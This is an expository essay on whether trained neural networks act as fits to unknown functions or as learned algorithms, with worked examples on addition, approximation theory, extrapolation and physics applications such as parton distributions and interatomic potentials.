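# Neural networks as approximators of unknown functions and as learners of algorithms

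## A function, an algorithm and a trained network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical formula with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. In training, a computer sets the weights by working through examples, without being told the rule that connects them. These networks recognise images, estimate physical quantities and, as language models, write text and code. A large language model has billions of weights, which come with no explanation of how the model gets its answers.

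People who work with neural networks describe what training produces in two ways. Physicists often treat a network as a fitting tool, with weights that make its output closely match a function nobody can write down. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, have hoped that training can also leave a compact procedure in the weights, which a person could find and write out as ordinary code. The difference affects what to expect from a network on inputs unlike its training examples, and whether anyone can check how it works.

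### What a network computes and what training changes

The smallest part of a network is a unit, or neuron. It takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with one more constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear rule to the total. A popular rule replaces negative totals with zero. Many units side by side make a layer, and a network is a stack of layers. With one layer of such units the whole computation is

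y = W₂ · max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where x is the list of input numbers, y the output, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are lists of constants. Bigger networks repeat this pattern and mix in a few other operations.

Training changes only the weights and constants in the formula, which start at random values. The computer runs the network on example inputs and measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. It then uses calculus to find which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes, and repeats. *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, describes this as curve fitting and treats a language model as an approximation to the function that gives the next piece of internet text. Its best example is a program that learnt Atari games. An older method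 used a lookup table, which stored input-output pairs with no rule connecting them and had a row for each state of the game and a column for each action. In Pong the state is six continuously varying numbers (two paddle positions, and the position and velocity of the ball), so exactly the same state almost never occurs twice and the table is useless. In 2013 Mnih and colleagues replaced the table with a network, which allowed the program to act sensibly in states that were only similar to earlier ones.

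Language models use a network design called the transformer. It works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words, groups of digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). This is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position, a vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several heads, and a head compares the vector at its own position with those at earlier positions, weights them by how well they match, and adds a blend of information from them to the residual stream. In "367 + 589 =", one head at the equals sign might copy information about 367 and another might copy information about 589. MLP layers work on each position separately. Each MLP neuron responds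 to a pattern in the stream and adds a fixed vector back in proportion to its response. After the last layer, another table of weights converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers have studied extensively, has 12 layers of each kind. Each attention layer has 12 heads, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, the residual stream is 768 numbers wide, and the model has about 124 million weights.

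### Where the two pictures come from

In a 2023 LessWrong discussion, __RicG__ remarked that physicists often regard a neural network as a many-parameter fit to "a really complex function we don't have the mathematical form of". The remark appears in *All of __RicG__'s Comments + Replies* and was made under __RicG__'s post *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, which warned that an AI able to decipher its own weights could rewrite itself as ordinary code and then improve that code very fast. This is one forum user's summary of a habit in physics, and __RicG__ disclaimed expertise in neural networks, but it does describe a real attitude. Somebody who wants accurate numbers for a quantity without a known formula can be content with the fit and need not care what the weights mean. Mathematicians have also proved that a large enough network can fit any continuous function on a bounded range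 as closely as one likes.

The hope of finding algorithms has an older and much better documented source in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). The paper examines InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories, neuron by neuron and weight by weight. It reports that "you can literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights", though the researchers had expected a mess.

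Olah and colleagues' most thorough case is a family of neurons that respond to curves, each neuron to curves of one orientation. Such a neuron takes input from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, each through a five-by-five grid of weights. The weights along the shape of the curve are large and positive if the simpler detector has the same orientation, and negative if it has the opposite one. A short piece of curve running the right way therefore raises the neuron's activation, and a piece running the wrong way lowers it. Olah and colleagues then set all the weights of a curve detector by hand from this description, and the result behaved much like the trained one. Deeper in the network they found a car detector that responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom.

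From such cases they drew three claims, which they labelled speculative. The first is that networks consist of understandable features, where a feature is a neuron or combination of neurons that tracks some property of the input. The second is that weights connect these features into circuits, each of which accounts for one piece of the network's behaviour. The third, for which they had only anecdotal evidence, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They also described an obstacle to the first two claims, which is that some neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a weight connects two neurons that each have five meanings, it stands for 25 connections at once. Even the curve detectors had many smaller weights whose role nobody understood.

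The hand-built detector is good evidence that the description of that circuit is correct, because a wrong description is unlikely to have produced a working copy. But it covers only one detector in one image network, and Olah and colleagues wrote that they had only begun to study that network.

__RicG__ extended the hope to thought in general, and expected networks to turn out to be "a crude approximation of a hard-coded cognition algorithm". Seth Herd, a user with a couple of decades of experience with neural networks, disagreed about most of cognition. He granted that arithmetic reduces to a short algorithm. Planning may have a core that does too, since a search through possible moves takes little code. But a search is only as good as its estimates of which moves are promising, and he argued that those estimates come from large networks that nobody could compress much. Neither offered measurements,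 but their disagreement is still useful because it allows the answer to differ from task to task.

### Three ways to add

A function is a rule that assigns one output to each input, whatever method computes it. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that computes a function and is much shorter than a list of the function's values. The neuroscientist David Marr illustrated the difference with a cash register in his book *Vision* (1982). According to the University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, the theory of addition defines what the register computes, the algorithm is to add the lowest digits first and carry, and wires and transistors execute it. Many algorithms can compute the same function, and so can methods that barely count as algorithms.

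A lookup table for adding two whole numbers from 0 to 999 needs a million entries, such as 367 + 589 = 956, because each number has a thousand possible values. The table gives the right answer for every pair in that range. It doesn't relate its entries to one another, so a misprint in one would leave all the others correct.

Partial rules can do the same job with less storage. One kind of rule uses only the last digits. If they are 7 and 9, for example, the answer ends in 6. A hundred such rules cover all the cases. Another kind uses only rough size. If the first number lies between 365 and 369 and the second between 585 and 589, the answer lies between 950 and 958. With the range cut into blocks of five, 40,000 rules of this kind cover every pair. Each rule that applies gives one point to every answer it allows. For 367 + 589, the last-digit rule gives a point to 200 answers and the size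 rule to nine, and only 956 gets two points. For each of the million pairs, only the correct answer gets two points, because nine consecutive numbers never contain two with the same last digit. Each rule is a heuristic, a simple rule that holds for part of the inputs and makes some answers more likely. The whole set is a bag of heuristics. Their contributions add up to an answer, and the order in which the rules apply makes no difference.

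Children learn column addition at school. To add 367 and 589, they add 7 and 9 to get 16, write 6 and carry 1. They then add 6, 8 and the carried 1 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1. Finally, they add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, so the answer is 956. The method needs a small lookup table of the 100 sums of two single digits, a rule for carrying and an instruction to move one column left. It is an algorithm because it reuses the table for every column.

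The three methods give the same answers inside the range but not outside it. The big table has no row for 1,367 + 589. The bag of heuristics has a rule that makes the answer end in 6, but no size rule covers 1,367, so 200 candidates remain tied. Column addition gives the correct answer, 1,956, and would also work for numbers with a thousand digits.

### What counts as a closed form

When physicists say they don't know the mathematical form of a function, they usually mean that they have no closed form for it. A closed form is a formula built from finitely many operations of an agreed set, such as arithmetic, roots, exponentials and sines. Whether a function has a closed form therefore depends on which operations are allowed. Borwein and Crandall (2010), in *Closed Forms*, discussed seven approaches to defining the term and argued that there is no single right one, because the standard varies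 between communities and changes over time.

The pendulum is a good example. For small swings its period is 2π√(L/g), where L is the length and g the acceleration due to gravity. For a swing that starts at any angle α from the vertical, the exact period is

4√(L/g) · K(sin(α/2)), where K(k) = ∫₀^(π/2) dθ / √(1 − k² sin²θ).

No combination of elementary functions equals K, the complete elliptic integral of the first kind. Borwein and Crandall quote a Wikipedia article that described the elliptic form as "insoluble". They thought this misleading, since a computer evaluates K very quickly, and they counted the formula as closed. Cook (2026) also allows non-elementary functions in a closed form. *Closed-form solution to the nonlinear pendulum equation* gives the pendulum's angle at every moment in terms of Jacobi elliptic functions, which are related to K and are not elementary.

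A function with no elementary formula can still have a short algorithm. *Approximations for the period of the simple pendulum* uses repeated averaging to find the period of a pendulum released at an angle α from the vertical. The algorithm starts with the numbers 1 and cos(α/2), then repeatedly replaces them with their ordinary average and the square root of their product until the two agree. The exact period is the small-swing period divided by the number they settle on. For a pendulum that starts from the horizontal, the pair begins as 1 and 0.7071, becomes 0.8536 and 0.8409, and then agrees to four decimals at 0.8472. The period is therefore 1/0.8472, or 1.18, times the small-swing value, which matches the 18 per cent excess that Borwein and Crandall report.

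Failing to find an elementary formula in a network's weights therefore does not rule out a short procedure. It would also be a mistake to assume that a closed form must be short. A trained network consists of finitely many operations, so it already meets the definition of a closed form if the agreed set of operations includes its nonlinear rule, but it is enormously long.

### The forward pass and a shorter procedure inside it

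The word "algorithm" has the same problem. A forward pass, one run of the network from input to output, is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps that a person could carry out on paper. In this sense every network runs an algorithm, even one that has memorised a table of sums or has random weights. *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* relies partly on this sense when it argues that matrix multiplications and activation functions can be restated as explicit functions. They can, but the restatement is as long as the network and explains no more than the weights do.

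The claim becomes interesting when the procedure is much shorter than the forward pass. Suppose a transformer adds three-digit numbers correctly. Perhaps some of its neurons compute digit sums, others register a carry, and later layers combine the two. A few lines of code could then replace millions of multiplications and predict the network's answers to sums it was not trained on. The network might instead hold thousands of partial rules like those above, which would still be shorter than a million entries but much longer than a few lines of code. Or the best description of what it does may be barely shorter than its weights.

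The short procedure also has to be the one the network uses. Matching outputs are weak evidence of this, because column addition written in code can give the same answers as a network that adds by some other method. The intermediate steps have to match too. If the code computes a carry, something in the network has to serve as the carry, and altering it should change the answer as it would in the code. Even a network that carries could fail on long enough numbers, because column addition repeats its step for every digit, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers in which to produce each token.

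All of this is consistent with the fitting picture, because training fits a function in every case, and any of these means can produce the fit. *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators* insists on curve fitting but concedes that functions are so general that an approximator could in principle implement an agent. By the same reasoning, it could implement column addition. Some researchers suppose that deep learning works because it tends to find short programs. On Herd's view, it would find them for only a few tasks, such as arithmetic, and most of what a language model does would have no program much shorter than the weights.

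## How a network approximates a function without a formula

The universal approximation theorem guarantees that a large enough network can fit any continuous function on a bounded range. George Cybenko and others proved early versions in 1989. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, credit Leshno and colleagues (1993) with finding the exact condition the theorem places on the activation function, the fixed nonlinear rule each unit applies to its total.

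### What the universal approximation theorem guarantees

The theorem concerns a continuous function f on a compact set K of inputs. Compact means closed and bounded, so K could be all lists of d numbers from 0 to 1, endpoints included. Suppose the activation function σ is continuous and is not a polynomial. Then for every tolerance ε > 0, however small, there are a number of units m and constants aⱼ, wⱼ and bⱼ for which

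|f(x) − [a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)]| < ε for every x in K.

The sum in square brackets is a network with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between input and output. Polynomial activation functions fail because they limit the sum's degree. If σ is a cubic, every such sum is a polynomial of degree three or less, however many units it has, and most continuous functions are not close to any such polynomial. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), replaces negative totals with zero and qualifies because it is not a polynomial.

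The theorem doesn't give a value for m, which may be extremely large, or a way to find the constants, which training might never reach. It also applies only on K, so two networks that both satisfy it can differ by any amount elsewhere. In *Recent developments at the intersection of AI and theoretical physics*, Ruehle (2025) argues that physicists should worry about whether a network can learn the function with finite resources, and about how to get the function they want rather than one that resembles it over part of the range. He tells them not to worry that networks are too restrictive.

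### Drawing a parabola with straight lines

With one input, an approximation is easy to build by hand. A ReLU unit of the form max(0, x − t) contributes nothing up to t and a straight slope after it, so a weighted sum of such units is a line that bends at each t. To draw x² between 0 and 1 with n straight pieces, put the bends at 1/n, 2/n and so on, and choose the slopes so that the line meets the curve at every bend. The network is

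(1/n) · max(0, x) + (2/n) · [max(0, x − 1/n) + max(0, x − 2/n) + … + max(0, x − (n−1)/n)].

The line's slope starts at 1/n and grows by 2/n at each bend. Between neighbouring bends a and b, the line lies above the curve by (x − a)(b − x). This gap is largest halfway, where it equals 1/(4n²). Ten pieces give a maximum error of 0.0025, and a maximum error of one millionth takes 500 pieces and 500 units. The result is like a lookup table of squares with straight lines drawn between the entries. The same method can approximate other curves by using different slopes.

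A deeper network can do the same job with far fewer units. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, started from a tent-shaped function g, which equals 2x for x up to ½ and 2(1 − x) from there to 1. Three ReLU units compute it:

g(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½) + 2·max(0, x − 1).

Applying g to its own output turns the graph's one tent into two, and each further application doubles the number of tents. After m applications, the graph has 2^(m−1) tents and 2^m straight pieces.

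These tents are just the corrections that a rough drawing of x² needs. The straight line y = x meets the parabola at 0 and 1 and is too high by ¼ in the middle. Subtracting one tent of height ¼ leaves two pieces, each too high by 1/16 in its own middle, and subtracting two tents of height 1/16 leaves four pieces. A parabola bends equally everywhere, so at each stage all the gaps have the same height and one row of equal tents corrects them all. If gₛ stands for g applied s times, the approximation after m stages is

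x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/4² − … − gₘ(x)/4^m,

with a maximum error of 2^(−2m−2). For x = 0.3 the successive tent values are 0.6, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8, and the approximations are 0.15, 0.1, 0.09375 and 0.090625, on the way to 0.09.

Each stage divides the maximum error by four, so nine stages bring it below one in a million and 19 below one in a trillion. The version in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) needs at most five units per layer, so it can reach one in a trillion with 95 units, while the one-layer network would need 500,000. Yarotsky proved that, however the bends are placed, the number of units in a network with a single hidden layer has to grow at least in proportion to 1/√ε, where ε is the maximum error, for any smooth target that isn't a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions.

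The deep network also contains a procedure. It starts with two copies of x, then repeatedly applies g to one copy and subtracts a shrinking fraction of the result from the other. Like column addition, it reuses one small step for as many digits as the user wants. The procedure would take a few lines of code, and the code's intermediate values are the values that pass from layer to layer. The wide network computes almost the same function with no repeated step. Yarotsky chose his weights by hand, though, so his construction doesn't show what training would have produced.

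Three copies of the squaring network can multiply two numbers, because xy = ½[(x + y)² − x² − y²]. Repeated multiplication and addition then give any polynomial. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses this construction to show that deep ReLU networks can be far more efficient than shallow ones for polynomials and some trigonometric functions.

### The curse of dimensionality

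The parabola has one input. With more inputs, the obvious method is to cut the input space into small cells and fit the function in each. Mukherjee and Talukdar describe a construction of this kind that needs on the order of (1/δ)^d units for d inputs and cells of side δ. Ten cells along each side make 1,000 cells for three inputs, but 10^100 for a hundred inputs, which is far too many to use. Even a grey image ten pixels wide and ten high has a hundred inputs.

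Cleverer methods do not help much in the worst case. DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved in 1989 that any method with adjustable parameters faces a similar explosion. Take all functions of d inputs between 0 and 1 whose values and derivatives up to order r stay between −1 and 1. A method that can approximate every one of them to within ε needs at least about

ε^(−d/r)

parameters, up to a constant factor. For an error of 0.01 and two derivatives, this is 1,000 parameters when d = 3 and 10^100 when d = 100. Smoothness helps, and a function of a hundred inputs with a hundred bounded derivatives would bring the bound down to 100. The trouble is that the smoothness has to grow along with the number of inputs.

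The bound depends on the assumption that a small change in the target function causes only a small change in the parameters. Yarotsky notes that the best weights of a network do not behave this way in general. Without the assumption, he could prove only the weaker bound ε^(−d/(2r)), which is still 10^50 in the example with a hundred inputs. Some networks do achieve smaller errors without the assumption. *Error bounds for deep ReLU networks using the Kolmogorov–Arnold superposition theorem* (2019) reports his later result that very deep networks with W weights fit functions of limited steepness with errors of order W^(−2/d). This halves the exponent in the number of weights needed for a given error, but the exponent still grows with the number of inputs.

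### Why real targets can be easier

Trained networks nevertheless classify photographs with many thousands of pixels. These bounds all apply to a method that must handle the hardest functions in a very broad class, so the natural explanation is that the functions people care about are much easier. Theorists have proposed several reasons why they are easier, but in each case the mathematics is better established than the link to real data.

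Any reasonable function is a sum of waves of different frequencies. In 1993, Andrew Barron considered functions for which the total of each wave's size multiplied by its frequency is finite. He proved that one hidden layer of m units can approximate such a function with an error of order 1/√m, where the error is a root-mean-square average over a ball of inputs, not a maximum. The exponent does not depend on the number of inputs, so four times as many units halve the guaranteed error whether there are three inputs or a hundred. Mukherjee and Talukdar report that in 1996 Makovoz improved the exponent from ½ to ½ + 1/(2d), where d is the number of inputs, and showed that no further improvement is possible. At d = 100, the best exponent is therefore 0.505. However, the constant factor in the error grows with Barron's total, which can itself become enormous as inputs are added. The theorem is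 useful for photographs or text only if the total stays modest there, which is an assumption about the data.

A second kind of easy function works in stages, on a few quantities at a time. Suppose a function of a hundred inputs combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and continues until one number is left. It contains 99 steps with two inputs each, and a deep network can copy this arrangement layer by layer. At an error of 0.01 and with two derivatives, the formula above gives about 100 parameters per step, so the whole function needs roughly 10,000 instead of 10^100, not counting any extra needed to offset errors that build up between steps.

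*Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality* (2016) reviews the theory of such compositional functions and adds the requirement that their steps be local, meaning that each takes only a few inputs. Composition alone is not enough, since addition is a composition and gains nothing from depth. The review concedes that arguments for why practical problems should have this form are "not (yet) rigorous", and conjectures that the wiring of the human cortex shapes both language and the problems people choose. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a doctoral thesis, still argues for locality and compositionality as the two key principles of deep learning.

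#### When depth is necessary

The tent function is also the basis of the best-known proof that some functions need depth. *A lattice-based approach to the expressivity of deep ReLU neural networks* (2019) explains the idea by counting straight pieces. Extra units in a layer add functions together, which adds their piece counts, while extra layers compose functions, which multiplies the counts. Matus Telgarsky used this difference to prove a theorem, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states precisely. For every sufficiently large L, a ReLU network with on the order of L² layers and L² units computes a function on [0,1] that differs by at least 1/32 on average from the output of every network with at most L layers and 2^L units. One such function is the tent composed L² + 2 times. The shallower network cannot make enough bends to follow it, so it misses a fixed share of the area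 under the tents.

It is less clear how much this matters for real data. A tent composed k times has slopes of 2^k, and it is hard to think of a measured quantity that rises and falls so steeply. Eldan and Shamir, in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015), found much tamer functions of d inputs that a network of moderate size can compute with two hidden layers, but that take exponentially many units with one. Similar results for deeper networks have been difficult to prove. According to *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021), a proof that no network of moderate size and depth six can approximate some well-behaved function would also settle a question about logic circuits that the standard methods of complexity theory probably cannot resolve. The theorems therefore establish that some functions require depth, but not that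 recognising a dog is one of those cases.

Representing a function also differs from learning it. *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021) proves that standard training algorithms cannot learn the sign of Telgarsky's sawtooth (whether it is positive or negative), even in networks deep enough to represent it. A very short procedure computes the sawtooth, so training may never find a procedure even when it is short and fits in the network. The result doesn't show that training would fail on x², which is easy to learn.

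#### The argument from physics

In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) argue that neural networks succeed because of how the physical world produces data. There are 2^(2^n) different functions that turn n yes-or-no inputs into a yes or no, so describing an arbitrary one takes 2^n bits, which exceeds the number of atoms in the universe once n is above 260. Networks of practical size can therefore represent only a tiny fraction of all functions, but the paper argues that the laws of physics confine real data to a similarly tiny fraction.

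The probability of data x given a cause y is written p(x|y), for example the probability of a particular image given that it shows a cat. Physicists call the quantity corresponding to −ln p(x|y) a Hamiltonian, and it acts as an energy. A network that can compute −ln p(x|y) for every y needs only one more standard layer to give the probability of each cause. In physics the Hamiltonian is usually a polynomial of degree two to four. It is also usually local, meaning that each variable interacts only with its neighbours, and it often has symmetries, such as being the same at every place or time.

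Together these properties greatly reduce the number of parameters. Lin and colleagues give the example of a recording of air pressure at n successive moments. A Hamiltonian of degree two has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 parameters, or 501,501 for a thousand moments. By their count, this falls to 2n, or 2,000, if only neighbouring moments interact, and to three if the same law also holds at every moment.

They proved that a network can exploit such simplicity. Four units with a smooth activation function can multiply two numbers as accurately as one likes, so a network of fixed size can compute a given polynomial to any accuracy. They also proved that multiplying n numbers takes 2^n units in a single hidden layer, while a tree of these four-unit multipliers takes about 4n. For 32 numbers, the single layer needs more than four billion units and the tree about 128. The proof that 2^n is the minimum requires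 the network to match the product term by term in a series expansion, so it doesn't rule out a smaller shallow network that multiplies to a fixed, coarse tolerance.

Lin and colleagues connect depth to the way data arise. For example, about ten cosmological numbers determine the pattern of density in the early universe, which determines the microwave background. That radiation reaches a satellite mixed with radio noise from our galaxy and is recorded as about 10^12 measurements. Lin and colleagues proved that if each stage depends only on the one before, the best inference from the measurements back to the causes can also proceed one stage at a time, so the function a network has to fit is a composition of functions, one for each stage.

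Lin and colleagues argued, but did not prove, that most data of interest come from processes like these. If someone records only some of the variables of a simple system, or some complicated function of them, the resulting distribution is generally messy. For drawings, text and music, they said only that they expected these to resemble natural data much more than random functions. They also warned that a trained network would not reproduce a simple Hamiltonian exactly even where one exists, so its weights may be a poor guide to whether the underlying law is simple. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) objects that the argument concerns the wrong functions. It holds that the interesting functions are those that, for example, recognise a dog from its pixels, and that the open question is how training finds them.

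### Outside the training range

These results cover only inputs in the set on which the approximation holds, and the hand-built parabolas can be very inaccurate outside it. The last piece of the ten-piece network has a slope of 1.9, and the line continues at that slope because it has no further bends. At x = 2 the network gives 2.9 instead of 4, and at x = 10 it gives 18.1 instead of 100. Yarotsky's network, whose procedure is correct only between 0 and 1, is even less accurate. The tent function is zero above 1, so the network subtracts nothing from x and outputs 2 at x = 2 and 10 at x = 10.

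Every ReLU network ends in straight lines like this, because it has finitely many pieces and the outermost ones extend without limit. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the last bend in a trained network is usually not far beyond the data, although in principle it could be. They proved that along any direction from the origin, a trained ReLU network with one hidden layer approaches a straight line, with a deviation that shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance. The proof assumes an idealised network that is infinitely wide and learns in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the training range always accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation. The networks failed to extend quadratic functions, cosines and square roots beyond that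 range.

They did extend linear functions beyond the training data, provided that the data covered all directions. If one input was always positive in training, or never changed, the errors outside the training range were much larger. Other activation functions change which targets a network can extend, but they don't remove the problem. Networks with the S-shaped function tanh extended a tanh target well but not other targets, and networks with a squaring activation extended a quadratic when they had two layers but not when they had four.

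Xu and colleagues also studied graph neural networks, which apply one small network to every node of a graph and combine the results from neighbouring nodes. These can find shortest paths in graphs larger than any in training. A standard method for shortest paths adds the length of each edge to the distance already travelled, then keeps the smallest total. If the designer builds the minimum step into the architecture, the small network has to learn only the addition, which is linear and extends well beyond the training range. If the architecture adds up the neighbours' results instead, the small network has to approximate the minimum with straight pieces, and the approximation fails outside that range. The success therefore depends on the designer supplying the nonlinear part of the algorithm. The proofs cover simple ReLU networks and a simplified graph network, and they do not carry over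 directly to transformers, whose attention layers are not made of straight pieces.

The preference for straight lines is an example of inductive bias, a learner's tendency to favor some functions over others that also fit the data. Some bias is unavoidable. If f fits the training points x₁ to xₙ exactly, so does f(x) + c(x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ) for any number c, and these functions can differ by any amount at other points. Ruehle gives the example of a hundred points that follow x³ with a little noise. A polynomial with a hundred coefficients can pass through all of them, but it can have up to 98 peaks and troughs and may swing wildly between the points.

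Contrary to this reasoning, a network with far more weights than data points often works well on unseen data. Ruehle describes a pattern called double descent, in which the error on unseen data rises as a network becomes just large enough to fit every point, then falls again as the network becomes much larger. Such a network has enough weights to represent a function that swings wildly, but training tends not to produce one. Xu and colleagues cite several studies in which training led ReLU networks to functions with few straight pieces. The architecture, the random starting weights and the training method all contribute to this bias, which the training error does not reveal.

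Physicists who use a network only within the range of their data can often accept whatever inductive bias it has, but the bias is decisive for which algorithm a network learns. A lookup table, a bag of heuristics and column addition all give the same answer for every sum of two numbers below 1,000, so training on those sums could produce any of them, depending on the bias. The hypothesis that deep learning tends to find short programs is a claim about this bias. Researchers can test such claims by giving a trained network a few new examples and examining how it generalizes from them.

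## What physicists use neural networks to fit

Physicists call a function unknown in at least three situations. Sometimes they cannot yet calculate it precisely enough from theory, so they infer it from measurements, as they do for the quarks inside a proton. Sometimes they know the equations that define it, but solving them every time they need a value would take too much computation, as with the energy of several thousand atoms. And sometimes they know from a theorem that the function exists, but nobody has a usable expression for it, as with one term in the theory of electrons in molecules.

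Physicists can run a slow calculation to check a network that approximates it, but to check a network fitted to measurements, they can only make more measurements.

### Quarks and gluons inside the proton

A proton consists of quarks and gluons, which physicists call partons. When two protons collide, the outcome depends on how much momentum each colliding parton carried. A parton distribution function f(x) gives the density of partons of one type that carry a fraction x of their proton's momentum. Theorists can calculate how f changes with the energy of the collision, but not its shape at the energy where they start, because the force between quarks is too strong there for their usual method of successive small corrections. Simulations of that force on a grid are not yet precise enough for collider experiments.

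The traditional solution is to guess a formula, such as a power of x times a power of 1 − x times a polynomial, and fit its few adjustable constants to collision data. Where data are scarce, this can understate the uncertainty, because the curves that fit the data may agree in a region without measurements only because the formula is too rigid to let them differ there.

The NNPDF collaboration uses neural networks to fit parton distributions. *A determination of parton distributions with faithful uncertainty estimation* (2008) calls the network "just an especially convenient functional form" and deliberately gives it redundant parameters. An earlier description of the method, in *Parton Distributions*, claims that it assumes only smoothness. That claim is too strong, because every network also has an inductive bias.

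To estimate the uncertainty, the collaboration makes about 100 artificial copies of the whole data set, called replicas, in which each measurement varies at random within its experimental error. A value measured as 0.50 ± 0.02 might be 0.51 in one replica and 0.47 in another. The collaboration then fits a separate network to each replica. For any quantity F that depends on the distributions, such as the rate of some type of collision, *Parton Distribution Function sensitivity studies using electroweak processes at LHCb* (2010) gives the best estimate and its uncertainty σ as

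⟨F⟩ = (1/N) Σₖ F[f⁽ᵏ⁾] and σ² = (1/(N − 1)) Σₖ (F[f⁽ᵏ⁾] − ⟨F⟩)²,

where f⁽ᵏ⁾ is the fit to replica k and N is the number of replicas. The curves lie close together where precise data constrain them and can spread out elsewhere. The networks have about 800 weights, according to *Hyperoptimisation algorithm for the next generation of PDF determinations* (2026), but nobody needs to interpret them, and two replicas could give similar curves with quite different weights.

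The same 2026 paper notes that replicas carry experimental errors through correctly only when the observables in the fit are linear in the distributions. The rate of a proton–proton collision is not linear, because it depends on the product of two distributions, one from each proton. In 2022, Courtoy and colleagues questioned whether such fits sample the possible distributions representatively, and *Response to "Parton distributions need representative sampling"* (2022) replied to them. Physicists can test the method on invented data from a curve they chose, but for the real proton they have no true curve to compare their fit with.

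### Three bodies under gravity

Newton's equations give the accelerations of three gravitating bodies in a few lines of algebra, but no practical formula gives their positions at a later time. Instead, a program called an integrator has to calculate their motion in many small steps. The motion is chaotic, so a tiny early error can grow large, and close encounters may require extremely short steps and many decimal places.

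Breen, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Newton vs the machine*, trained a network to predict the motion of three bodies without computing the intermediate steps. They considered only equal masses that start at rest in a plane, with one always starting at the same point. The second body's starting position then determines the third's, because the centre of mass is fixed. The network therefore takes only three inputs, a time and the second body's two starting coordinates, and returns the positions of two of the bodies at that time. It has ten hidden layers of 128 units. Its training data came from 9,900 simulations by Brutus, an integrator that tightens its tolerance and adds digits until the solution converges. These simulations and 100 more for validation took over ten days to compute.

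The best network covered 3.9 units of time, where one unit is roughly the time a body takes to cross the system. In the examples that Breen and colleagues show, the average error in position is at most 0.1, where 1 is the starting distance of the outermost body from the centre of mass. The network produces an answer in about a thousandth of a second, and Brutus takes on average 100,000 times as long. This comparison favours the network, because Brutus computes far more digits than an answer with errors of this size requires. The chaos is also fairly mild over such a short period. Breen and colleagues estimate that a small difference in starting position typically grows about thirteenfold in two time units.

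### The exchange-correlation functional

The quantum state of a molecule's electrons depends on three coordinates for every electron, which makes exact calculations infeasible for all but small systems. In 1964 Hohenberg and Kohn proved that the lowest energy depends only on the electron density, a function of just three coordinates. Density functional theory (DFT) uses this result. It computes most of the energy by known methods and uses the exchange-correlation functional for the rest, which comes from quantum interactions among electrons. A functional is a rule that takes a whole function, here the density, and returns a number.

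The proof shows that the exact functional exists but gives no practical way to calculate it, so chemists use approximations. *Machine-learning-assisted modeling* (E, Han and Zhang, 2021) lists the functional among the problems for which physicists still lack good models. In 2025 Luise and colleagues at Microsoft reported that Skala, a neural-network functional, predicts the energy needed to split small molecules into atoms with errors below one kilocalorie per mole, the usual standard for chemical accuracy. They trained it on energies from much slower methods that work with the full quantum state. For chemistry in general, they claimed only that Skala is about as accurate as the best existing functionals of a type that needs more computation.

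Most networks that predict the energy of atoms learn from DFT calculations that use one of the older approximations, so even a perfect fit would reproduce that approximation's errors.

### From atomic positions to forces

To simulate a material, a computer calculates the force on every atom, moves the atoms a very short distance and repeats this up to millions of times. Density functional theory (DFT) can supply the forces, but its computing time grows with the cube of the number of atoms. The traditional alternative was a guessed formula for the energy. In *Generalized Neural-Network Representation of High-Dimensional Potential-Energy Surfaces*, Behler and Parrinello (2007) warned that such a formula can give qualitatively wrong results where its form doesn't suit the material, and replaced it with a neural network.

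A network that took the raw coordinates as input would have two defects. It would generally give a different energy if someone swapped the labels of two identical atoms, and it would work for only one number of atoms. Behler and Parrinello avoided both by describing the surroundings of each atom separately, out to a cutoff distance R_c of 6 ångströms (Å), or 0.6 billionths of a metre. One of the numbers that describe atom i is

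Gᵢ = Σⱼ exp(−η(Rᵢⱼ − Rₛ)²) · ½[cos(πRᵢⱼ/R_c) + 1].

The sum runs over all neighbours j within the cutoff, Rᵢⱼ is the distance to neighbour j, and η and Rₛ are constants. The exponential gives the most weight to neighbours at a distance close to Rₛ, and the cosine factor makes a neighbour's contribution fall smoothly to zero at the cutoff.

Suppose that η is 1, Rₛ is 2 Å, and the atom has neighbours at 2 Å and 3 Å. The nearer neighbour contributes 1 × 0.75 and the other 0.37 × 0.5, so Gᵢ is 0.93. Rotating the whole structure changes none of the distances, and relabelling the neighbours changes only the order of the sum, so neither affects Gᵢ. Other descriptions of the same kind use the angles between pairs of neighbours. In the silicon model, 48 such numbers describe each atom, however many neighbours it has.

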